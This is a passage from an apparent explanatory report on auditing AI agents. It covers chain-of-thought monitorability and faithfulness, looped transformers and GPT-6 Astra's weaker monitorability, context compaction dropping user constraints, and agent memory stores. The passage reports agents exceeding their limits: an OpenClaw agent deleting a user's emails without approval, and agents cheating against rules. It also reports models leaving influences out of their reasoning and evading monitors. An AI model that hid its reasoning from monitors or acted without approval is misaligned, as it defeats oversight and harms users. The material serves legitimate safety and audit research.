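      = (0.80 - 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25

score = share of those runs whose reasoning cites the cue / R
        (capped at 1)
```

If the reasoning gave the note as a reason in only 5 per cent of those runs, the score would be 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2. A perfect score is 1, but a model could get it by citing everything in its input as a reason.

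The calculation can't identify which runs the note decided, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about many runs taken together. Ortiz asked about a single booking. The airline could tell her that the note often matters in cases like hers and how often the agent's reasoning leaves it out, but not whether the note decided her own flight.

### When a task needs the reasoning

A model can copy the answer suggested by a hint without any reasoning and then write a plausible argument for it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues raised this objection in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), arguing that the earlier failures came from questions the models could answer without writing anything. When the researchers chose tasks that the models could do well only by reasoning in text, the models had trouble hiding that reasoning from a monitor.

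A recent experiment on agents supports part of this reply. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent has to archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. From time to time, a background job flips the lock on a file and identifies the file, but doesn't report whether it is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history in its context by counting the flips.

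In tests by Mouseli and Moayedi, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, aimed 22.8 per cent of its moves and deletions at locked files when it didn't reason first. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the context. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2 per cent to between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent. The content of the reasoning mattered too, since a row of dots of the same length didn't give the same benefit. An accurate table of which files were locked didn't either. Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, and the agent followed that reasoning even though it contradicted the actual history. This is close to the test of causal relevance that Barez and colleagues ask for, in which changing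 the written reason should change the action.

Reasoning from earlier turns was a less reliable guide. In some runs, an old note in the context had correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later announcement meant that it was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases. With fresh reasoning, it did so in 21, usually because it confused the new announcement with an earlier one, as far as the experimenters could tell. In a separate set of runs, labels showing the order of events halved these errors from 26 to 13. Someone reading the agent's reasoning could have seen the mistake, because the agent wrote down the wrong conclusion before acting on it.

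Reasoning can drive an action, but much of it may have no effect. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when nine open models settled on an answer. After each step of reasoning, they translated the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They treated the model as committed once this passed 30 per cent, and compared that point with when the correct answer first appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on only 61.9 per cent of steps, on average. In 58 per cent of the mismatches they detected, the model had already committed by the internal measure but went on writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers almost unchanged.

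Thirty per cent is a low threshold for counting a model as committed to an answer, especially on questions with four options, though Li and colleagues report stable results for thresholds from 10 to 50 per cent. The gap also varied widely between tasks. One model's readings agreed with its text on 91 per cent of steps in a set of logic puzzles, and another's on 4 per cent in a planning test. Agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more. This is evidence against the hope that useful reasoning will also be accurate reasoning, although a sentence written after the model has committed to an answer can still state the true reason.

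Bürger and colleagues produced a more direct counterexample to Emmons and colleagues' claim. They gave models patient records with 22 attributes and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases that a model diagnosed correctly less than 1 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately. In those cases the model can't have worked out the diagnosis first and invented the reasoning afterwards. With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex must still have contributed to at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" to at least 24 per cent. In its written reasoning, the model almost never gave either as a reason for its diagnosis.

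The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry affected the answer mostly by changing the written reasoning, even though the text never named them. To check whether the model had instead added the attribute at the last moment, the team took reasoning written without it, stopped at the point where the model had settled on an answer, and only then inserted the attribute. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry.

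They conclude that calling written reasoning "necessary" for a task is too coarse. The task may need written reasoning even if the influence a monitor is looking for can act without it, or that influence may be spread thinly over many sentences about other things. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when a model has to spend a long, unbroken stretch of computation mainly on what the monitor is looking for, and they think the tasks of Emmons and colleagues probably required this. This is still a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights. If it's right, reading the reasoning is a better way to catch an agent working out how to copy itself to another machine than to find out whether a note about early flights influenced its choice of the 10:40 flight.

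### Running the same layers several times

All of this assumes that the work a model can do per token stays modest. Recurrent depth increases that work by sending the model's internal state through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Engineers call a model built this way a looped transformer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, as an example. Its 22 layers run twice for every token, so it does 44 layers' worth of computation but stores weights for only 22. One version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layers' worth of computation.

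Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a version of opaque serial depth that companies could calculate and publish before they train a model. It counts a token as readable only if the model first learned to use it by imitating human material such as text or code, and if later changes to the design haven't turned it into a code for something else. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

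```
layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(context length) + 17)
```

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Running all its layers twice would double this to 17,200. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so a single extra pass would take this imaginary model slightly past the deepest of them. It would still be far shallower than a model that reasoned in internal numbers for thousands of steps.

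A looped model can also write a chain of thought, as other models do. The Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) describes the final answer as such a model's only natural-language output, but Raschka explains that the extra passes take place before each token, including each token of the reasoning. These passes may reduce how much the model needs to write, but they don't stop it from writing its reasoning.

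### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026. A few days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn states this as fact and adds that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka, writing a week after the release, considered recurrent depth "highly likely" but noted that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said publicly that the depth of the computation in its current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka notes that this could just mean twice as many ordinary layers.

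In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, describes a test in which another model, acting as a monitor, has to answer a question about how Astra handled a task. The question may be whether a planted cue influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took, or whether it cheated. The score reflects both the cases the monitor catches and the innocent ones it correctly clears. At most lengths of reasoning, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol, both when it saw only the reasoning and when it saw everything. It scored higher on Astra when it saw only the actions and final answers.

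Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning. Astra often wrote little, and sometimes nothing, so the monitor had less to read. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, the gap mostly closed, except in two sets of tests. One set consists of health questions in which the planted cue is a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra seemed to argue for them on independent grounds. Astra's final answers in this test did cite the cue more often than Sol's, so someone who read only the answers would have learned more about the cue's role from Astra.

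The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra can solve competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. It estimated that the problems Astra solves in half of its attempts take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its figure.

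OpenAI also tested whether Astra can control the form of its reasoning when a user asks, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. In reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

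However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs. In one test, the model had to secretly solve a mathematics problem that required at least 1,000 tokens of work while doing a programming task. A monitor that could see the full run detected the mathematics every time. This agrees with the claim that hard tasks force reasoning into the text. But fewer tasks are now hard enough to do so, and OpenAI expects that further drops of this size would make it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

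### Is the architecture to blame?

Pachocki thinks reasoning is getting harder to monitor "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and the system card provides some support for this. Astra's control over its reasoning increased especially during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the increase, and fairly confident that grading the reasoning directly doesn't either. It found that Astra's ability to work without written reasoning grew alongside this control.

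Raschka suspects that much of the change reflects a better model, which makes fewer false starts and so writes less. He compares Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that uses about 80 per cent more tokens for similar performance, and doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer. Redwood Research is less reassured. It calls the cause unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

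OpenAI's denial concerns only control over the reasoning. Extra depth would most plausibly affect how much the model can do before it has to write. For that ability, the system card reports the correlation but doesn't identify a cause. Still, the institute's estimate rose more than eightfold from Sol to Astra, while Pachocki puts the difference in depth between GPT-4 and Astra at no more than twofold. Greater depth alone is unlikely to explain the jump, unless a small increase in depth has a very large effect.

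It is also unclear whether Pachocki's figure is the depth for one token or for a whole answer. In Nanbeige's design this makes no difference, because each pass over a new token can use only the results of the same pass over earlier tokens. If the first pass over a new token could instead use results from the last pass over the previous one, the unwritten chain could grow with every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find the same kind of growth in older recurrent networks, where depth increases in proportion to the length of the text. Outsiders can't check which description fits Astra without more detail about its design, which Pachocki has promised to share, according to Kahn.

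Some critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance there, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on a common standard.

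Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the idea on small open models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect Astra's internals. Ouro lets users choose the number of passes, so the researchers could change the depth without changing the weights. They planted cues in eight sets of questions and, in some runs, told the model not to mention the cue. With that instruction, going from four passes to eight lowered the monitorability score of the version with 1.4 billion weights from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science questions and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering questions. On the other five sets, the scores hardly changed or showed no clear trend. Changes in accuracy didn't explain the pattern.

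Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no sign that the looped ones were less monitorable overall. That comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training data and other ways. Together, the two results weaken both the claim that looping is harmless and the claim that it ruins monitoring. Ouro normally runs four passes, so eight is well outside its usual setting. A model of that size is also a poor stand-in for Astra. OpenAI could settle much of the question by training two models that are identical except that one has loops, and publishing both sets of scores.

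### Reading the network directly

If the written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can look at the network's internal activity instead. Li and colleagues did this with the logit lens. A transformer's last operation turns its internal state into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this operation early, to the state at an intermediate layer, to show roughly what the model would write if its computation ended at that layer.

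Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the model's internal numbers. They run the model on many inputs for which they know the fact, record the numbers and look for a pattern that goes with the fact. Mouseli and Moayedi mention studies in which probes recovered the position on a game board from models that had been given only lists of moves. For the airline, a probe might show whether the network represented "this customer avoids early flights" when the agent chose.

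Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model used what the probe found, because a preference might be present in the network and play no part in the choice. Mouseli and Moayedi found a similar problem with a simpler readout, in which they asked their agents directly whether a file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Without reasoning, these answers became less reliable after a lock had changed, and Qwen3-8B's answers favoured the outdated value. Even agents that had the right answer didn't always act safely on it, and the answer and the action depended on different parts of the prompt.

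To show that an internal signal matters, researchers have to interfere with it. Li and colleagues took the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the correct answer, removed that component from the state at one layer and checked whether the final answer changed. If h is the internal state and d the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered state is

```
h' = h - a × (h · d) × d
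```

where a sets how hard to push. When a is 1, this removes exactly the part of h that points along d. They also tried 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect on the answer's probability. That makes it easier to find an effect, but larger values do more than remove the signal, since they push the state in the opposite direction.

An operator who rents a closed model can't use these methods, because they require the model's internal activity and usually its weights, and the provider's servers send back only text. The provider can use them, and OpenAI lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it's investigating. The airline could study an open model instead, but Mouseli and Moayedi got noticeably different results from two open models of similar size, so it would be risky to apply the findings to the model that booked Ortiz's flight. The airline can still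 rerun the agent with and without the note and compare the bookings with whatever reasoning the provider lets it see.

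## What an agent keeps in its context window and what it loses

The model keeps none of the conversation between calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time. The airline has to do the same to rerun the agent without the note. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, so the harness sends only what is new, but the provider still sends the model the older messages.

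### What the model receives

By the third call in the rebooking, the model's input held everything the harness had assembled at the start, plus the model's first two outputs and two tool results. A chat log would contain Ortiz's request and the agent's reply, but not the instructions, the policy, the tool descriptions or the note.

A log can also contain more than the model received. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a long thriller played out with Claude models in a single chat of more than six thousand messages. After one compaction, the model guessed wrongly about an event from a few scenes earlier. When EshAlora asked what it could see, it answered that it had only a brief summary and its own notes. This is one user's account, and a model's report of its own input isn't always reliable, but a harness that compacts a conversation does create this mismatch between the full log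 and the model's input. To know what the model received, an engineer needs the assembled input of each call, or a record of every item that the harness added, replaced or removed.

The provider's servers may also keep a cache of numbers from earlier calls. At each layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. If the beginning of the input hasn't changed since the last call, the provider can save time by reusing the stored keys and values for that part. This reuse failed when Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order. The cache gives the model no information beyond the input text, since the same model would compute the same numbers from the same text, so deleting it only makes the next call slower. The cache also isn't a readable history, because each token's numbers mix in information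 from the tokens before it, and nobody has a general way to turn them back into an account of what happened.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that shrink the cache by keeping only some of the earlier tokens. With such a method, the saved input could include a sentence that the model can no longer draw on directly.

### Reasoning that disappears between turns

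Many chat systems discard the model's reasoning once it has replied. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) uses Hangman to make this loss obvious. In the game, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. A model hosting the game can pick a word in its reasoning, but if the harness drops that reasoning, the word is gone by the next turn.

Suppose the board reads "_ A _ E" and the player guesses M. If the word is "game", the host must fill in the third letter, and if it's "lake", the host must say there is no M. The public conversation up to that point is the same in both cases. A model that sees only this conversation draws its reply from the same probabilities either way:

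```
reply ~ π(public conversation so far, new guess)
```

It therefore can't be sure of giving the right reply in both cases. Baldelli and colleagues use this to prove that no agent limited to the public conversation can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. The proof assumes the secret could be any word that still fits. A model that always chose "game" could stay consistent by choosing it again every turn, though its secret would be predictable.

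The researchers tested four open models, with 50 games for each combination of model and agent type. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a different candidate that fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Models that saw only the public conversation passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. When the harness kept all their reasoning, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent.

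A private working memory did about as well with much less computation. This is a short block of text, hidden from the player, that the harness puts back into the input every turn. When the harness made the model rewrite this block after each reply, the pass rate was 76 to 100 per cent, and the block was usually under 100 tokens long. Four existing memory systems had pass rates of only 0 to 14 per cent, because they are good at storing what people said in the conversation and nobody had said the secret word.

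Ortiz might come back an hour later and ask why she got the 10:40. If the harness has dropped the reasoning, the model can't recall it and has to compose an answer, which might still be right, from the remaining messages and tool calls, much as an outsider would. Some of the failing Hangman hosts likewise confirmed several different words as their secret.

Some harnesses keep reasoning, and losing it doesn't always hurt performance. Salle and colleagues removed old reasoning before each compaction while agents tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did no worse. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that private notes also have a drawback, because they give the model a place for thoughts that neither the user nor the provider can easily examine unless somebody sets up monitoring.

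### When the window fills up

The simplest way to make room is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages. A less drastic method is to prune tool results. Salle and colleagues tested a version that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The context still shows, for example, that the model searched for flights to Denver, but not what it found.

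Compaction replaces the whole conversation with a summary. Most harnesses start it when the conversation fills a certain fraction of the window, usually 90 to 95 per cent. Suppose the airline's model has a 200,000-token window and the harness compacts at 90 per cent. Ortiz now asks the agent to move her other October trips a day later, and adds, "Leave the Friday flight to Chicago alone, my sister is on it." The agent searches one route after another, and each set of results makes the conversation longer.

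1. After the model's latest output, the harness counts 181,000 tokens, which is over the limit of 180,000.
2. The harness adds a message asking the model to summarise its work. The model writes, "Goal: move Lena Ortiz's October trips one day later. Done: Denver, Seattle. Remaining: Chicago."
3. The harness discards the conversation. It builds a new input from the instructions, the policy, the tool descriptions, the summary and a request to continue.
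4. The model searches for Saturday flights to Chicago and calls update_reservation_flights.

No error appears, because the flight exists and the policy allows the change. The policy survived compaction because the harness supplies it again each time, while Ortiz's sentence was only in the messages the harness discarded. The model will write the next summary from this one, so the sentence can't come back unless Ortiz repeats it or the harness has saved a copy.

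An engineer who read the full chat log would see the customer's instruction and the later violation, and might conclude that the model had ignored the customer. The input for the last call would show that the instruction was no longer there. But the engineer can check that input only if the airline saved it, and some providers return the compacted state in a form that only their own servers can read.

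### The inbox that an agent emptied

Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger and triggered compaction, after which the agent deleted hundreds of messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill its processes.

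Yue says compaction lost her instruction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one, which was "the part I haven't figured out yet". The public evidence is her posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* raises the possibility that none of it is real. Her explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without the summary that OpenClaw wrote.

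Afterwards, Yue reminded the agent that she had told it not to act without her approval and asked whether it remembered. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have written the same reply even if compaction had removed every trace of the original instruction. The reply therefore doesn't show that the agent had known the rule all along.

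The agent also wrote the rule into its MEMORY.md file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in this file survives compaction, unlike an instruction given only in the chat.

### How often instructions go missing

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told to. They let the conversation grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it and sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails without approval after compaction in 30 of them.

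The before-and-after comparison is imperfect, because the agent got the extra message only after compaction and could have misread it as permission. It helps to compare sessions by whether the summary kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37 per cent). Restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so having the rule in the context helped a great deal but didn't guarantee compliance.

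In a broader test with constraints planted in long conversations, on average only 17 per cent survived compaction. Among 126 constraints already present in records of coding work, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent. On one set of conversations, retention was around 90 per cent for inputs of 10,000 tokens but fell steeply as they grew towards 100,000. Users could make a constraint more likely to survive by stating it late, repeating it or calling it important, but none of this made retention reliable.

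Results from newer and larger models are better, though still uneven. Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction, and the summaries that followed kept 81 per cent of them. They dropped 6.2 per cent of the constraints about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Ortiz's sentence about Chicago belongs to the last group. A second judging model put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent instead of 19, so the exact figures depend somewhat on which model judges whether a summary has kept a constraint.

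The gap between 17 and 81 per cent probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models, and they usually put the planted constraint at the very start of a conversation that had little to do with it. Real users' constraints are often part of the task itself, so a summary of the task will tend to include them.

Repeated compaction loses more of the user's constraints. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Even so, across three commercial models, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. A typical summary by GPT-5.3-Codex was missing 2.73 rules,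 compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents' task scores often hardly changed, so the loss of the rules is easy to miss. An agent that forgets which part of a program it has written can check the files on disk, but the rule against copying the original isn't in any of them. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so they did not find that losing the rules caused it. They suggest that cheating could even contribute to the loss, because a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

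One remedy is to keep the constraints in their own list. Wang and colleagues had a separate small model read only the user's messages and copy every lasting constraint into such a list, which the harness attached to each summary. More than 90 per cent of planted constraints then survived. To check whether this affected behaviour, they gave a model two options, one of which broke the constraint. It chose the permitted option about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone, little better than chance, and 93 to 96 per cent with the list. The list would also be a convenient record for the airline's engineer.

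### Which text an action depended on

To find out whether Ortiz's note affected the choice, an engineer can try context attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes looking for the text that caused an output (contributive attribution) from looking for text that supports it (corroborative attribution). The arrival time of the 10:40 supports the model's choice whether or not the model used it, while a sentence the model misread might have caused the choice without supporting it.

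The most direct method is leave-one-out scoring. The engineer removes one part of the input and measures how much less likely the same action becomes:

```
score(i) = ln P(action | whole input)
         - ln P(action | input without part i)
```

In the earlier hypothetical example, the booking rate was 0.80 with the note and 0.60 without it, so the note scores ln 0.80 − ln 0.60, or about 0.29. If removing a rule about baggage leaves the rate at 0.80, the rule scores zero.

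This score runs into the problem that Barez and colleagues raised, that one cause can stand in for another. Suppose the note and the word "sensible" had these effects:

```
in the input               probability of the 10:40
note and "sensible"                 0.80
"sensible" only                     0.78
note only                           0.79
neither                             0.30
```

Removing both the note and "sensible" cuts the probability by more than half. Removing only the note gives a score of about 0.03, and removing only "sensible" gives 0.01, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone.

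The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues call ContextCite removes many parts at once. It splits the context into sentences and makes random versions of it, each of which keeps about half of them. For each version, it computes the probability p that the model would produce the original output. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

```
ln(p / (1 - p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + w_d v_d
```

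Here each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if not, and its weight w is the sentence's score. The left-hand side is the logit, which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line so that a straight-line formula can fit them. For the four cases above, an ordinary least-squares fit gives both the note and "sensible" a weight of about 1.1, because some of the versions lack both. ContextCite also pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random versions were enough for a good fit.

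A faster alternative scores each token by the size of its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing that token changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens at once. But changing those numbers slightly differs from removing a sentence, so a large gradient is weaker evidence that the sentence mattered.

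All of these methods can miss an input's influence if the agent has already written text based on it. If the note led the model to write "a mid-morning flight is best", and the engineer removes the note but leaves that sentence in the input, the model may still book the 10:40 and the note will score close to zero. The engineer would have to remove the note before the model wrote that sentence and rerun the agent from there. An airline that rents a closed model can't compute gradients, and it usually has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

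### Asking a particular question about an action

One action can also raise several questions, which a single score for each sentence doesn't separate. In Ortiz's case, the policy may have permitted the change, while the flight number came from a search result. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore give the attribution system a question along with the record. Their test set, A3Bench, has 1,396 questions of four types about the actions of simulated agents. For each question, the system must find the source, which is where the relevant information or rule first appeared in the record, and the steps that carried it to the action.

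The system never calls the model that acted. It uses three small open models as stand-ins. For a question about where a flight number came from, it describes an alternative in which the agent goes ahead without committing to that number. Each stand-in then compares the actual action with this alternative, and the system calculates how sensitive the comparison is to every token in the record. It gives extra weight to tokens that resemble the question:

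```
weight = gradient size × exp(similarity to question / τ)
```

The constant τ controls how much weight the resemblance gets. If the three stand-ins agree on the most likely source, the system accepts that source. Otherwise, another small model chooses from their top candidates.

On 1,041 questions kept back for testing, the system found the right source 64.5 per cent of the time. The best of the four commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4 per cent when it simply read the record and answered. The averages conceal large differences between the types of question:

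| Type of question | An example from the airline | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule governed the change? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Source of a value | Where did the flight number come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of a failure | Which earlier error led to this step? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | What led the agent to send card details to a stranger? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

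An auditor who mainly wanted to know where values came from would do better with Claude than with the system, which often picks a later mention of a value instead of the first one. In one case, the system chose a step in which an agent reused a postcode and missed the earlier tool result that had introduced the postcode.

The right answers are partly a matter of judgement. A language model proposed them and people checked them, and in 17.6 per cent of cases at least one reviewer thought another source was also plausible. Excluding those cases didn't change the overall ranking.

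Liu and colleagues say they trace an action's basis in the visible record, not its cause inside the model. Their results support this, because stand-ins that behaved more like the acting model weren't consistently better at finding the sources. The system finds the text that a careful reader would connect with the action. Ortiz can use it to learn which search result supplied her flight number, but not whether the note led the agent to choose the 10:40.

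It also wouldn't explain why the agent moved her flight to Chicago. Attribution methods score the text in the input, and the agent made that mistake because a sentence was missing from it. To test for this, an engineer would have to suspect that something was missing, put Ortiz's sentence back and run the last call again.

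## What a memory store holds and whether its entries affect the agent

If the agent had saved Ortiz's sentence about Chicago in its memory store, compaction could not have erased it. But it would have protected her flight only if the harness had put it back into the context before the agent changed the booking and the model had then followed it. So the airline's engineer has to find out how an entry got into the store and whether it had any effect once the model received it.

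### Files, facts, indexes and graphs

The simplest memory store is a text file, such as OpenClaw's MEMORY.md, which anyone with access can read and edit. But a file that grows for months takes up more and more of the context window, so many systems store many short entries and fetch only a few for each task. They usually find these with a vector index, which represents each entry as a list of numbers and picks the entries whose numbers best match those of the current request. A graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "Lena Ortiz, lives in, Boston", which a program can follow from one fact to the next.

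*MemGPT* (2023) took its design from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk to make a computer's memory seem larger than it is. MemGPT similarly moves text in and out of the context window. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the context holds the instructions, recent messages and records in current use, while a searchable database holds all past messages. The model decides what to move and calls functions such as core_memory_append and archival_memory_search to move it.

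These calls go through the harness, so a log can include everything the model saved and searched for, but not a search it should have made and didn't. The survey calls one such failure "memory blindness", in which the agent has archived an important fact and no longer knows it exists. Such failures tend to be silent. Engineers need detailed logs of memory operations to diagnose them, but few current systems keep them.

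Letta, the successor to MemGPT, keeps some blocks of text permanently in the context and archives the rest in condensed form, according to *Context Cartography* (2026). Background processes reorganise the archive from time to time, so an entry can change without a user requesting it. Letta also supports git, a tool programmers use to record changes to their code, so an engineer could recover an earlier version of an entry.

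### The life of one entry

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system in which a language model makes most of the decisions. Suppose that in the spring Ortiz wrote, "Can you find something later? I can't make anything before nine." Mem0 gives the model this message, the agent's reply, the ten previous messages and a summary of the whole conversation. The model picks out facts worth keeping, and might write "Prefers not to fly before 9 a.m."

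Mem0 then finds the ten most similar entries in the store and gives them to the model with the new fact. The model chooses one of four operations. ADD creates a new entry, UPDATE adds detail to an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP leaves the store unchanged.

In this invented case, the model makes its mistake when it writes the note, because Ortiz was talking about only one trip. The note looks fine on its own, so an engineer can find the mistake only by comparing it with Ortiz's original message.

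| Step | What carries it out | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A language model extracts a fact | The entry, and the model's input and output if someone logs the call |
| Merge | A language model compares it with similar entries | A changed store, and the old wording only if the system keeps a history |
| Retrieve | Ordinary code ranks entries by numbers that a neural network computed | A ranking with scores, if someone logs the search |
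| Deliver | The harness inserts the text, or the agent fetches it with a tool | The text itself, in the model's input for that call |
| Revise or delete | A language model, a background process or a user | A new version or a gap, and an explanation only if someone recorded one |

Mem0 dropped most of the merging in April 2026, when it introduced an algorithm that extracts facts in a single model call and only adds entries. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new address no longer replaces the old one, according to Mem0's documentation. *Mem0*, a review of the open-source code as of May 2026, also found that the program inserts only new records and writes each addition to a history.

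This makes an investigation easier because the old wording is still there, but it also leaves the model with more outdated entries to sort out. The graph version of Mem0 that Chhikara and colleagues described was a compromise, in which a model could mark an old relationship as invalid without removing it. Mem0 reports that the new algorithm raised its score from 71.4 to 92.5 on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations. Those are the company's own figures for its hosted service, and answering questions about a conversation is a different skill from acting well on what it contained.

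### When an old note outranks a new one

To search a vector index, a program first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A neural network computes the embedding, and its developers train it to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The program then compares the request with each entry, usually by cosine similarity:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
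```

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result depends only on the directions of the two lists. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and most of the numbers have no simple meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only three, which stand for flying, time of day and home. Ortiz has since moved, and the store now holds both her old preference and a newer note:

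```

flying  time  home   length
request   "Find me a morning flight Thursday"     3      4     0       5
old note  "Prefers not to fly before 9 a.m."      4      3     0       5
new note  "Moved next to the airport, happy       2      3     6       7
           with the first departure"

request and old note:  (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
request and new note:  ( 6 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 7) = 0.51
```

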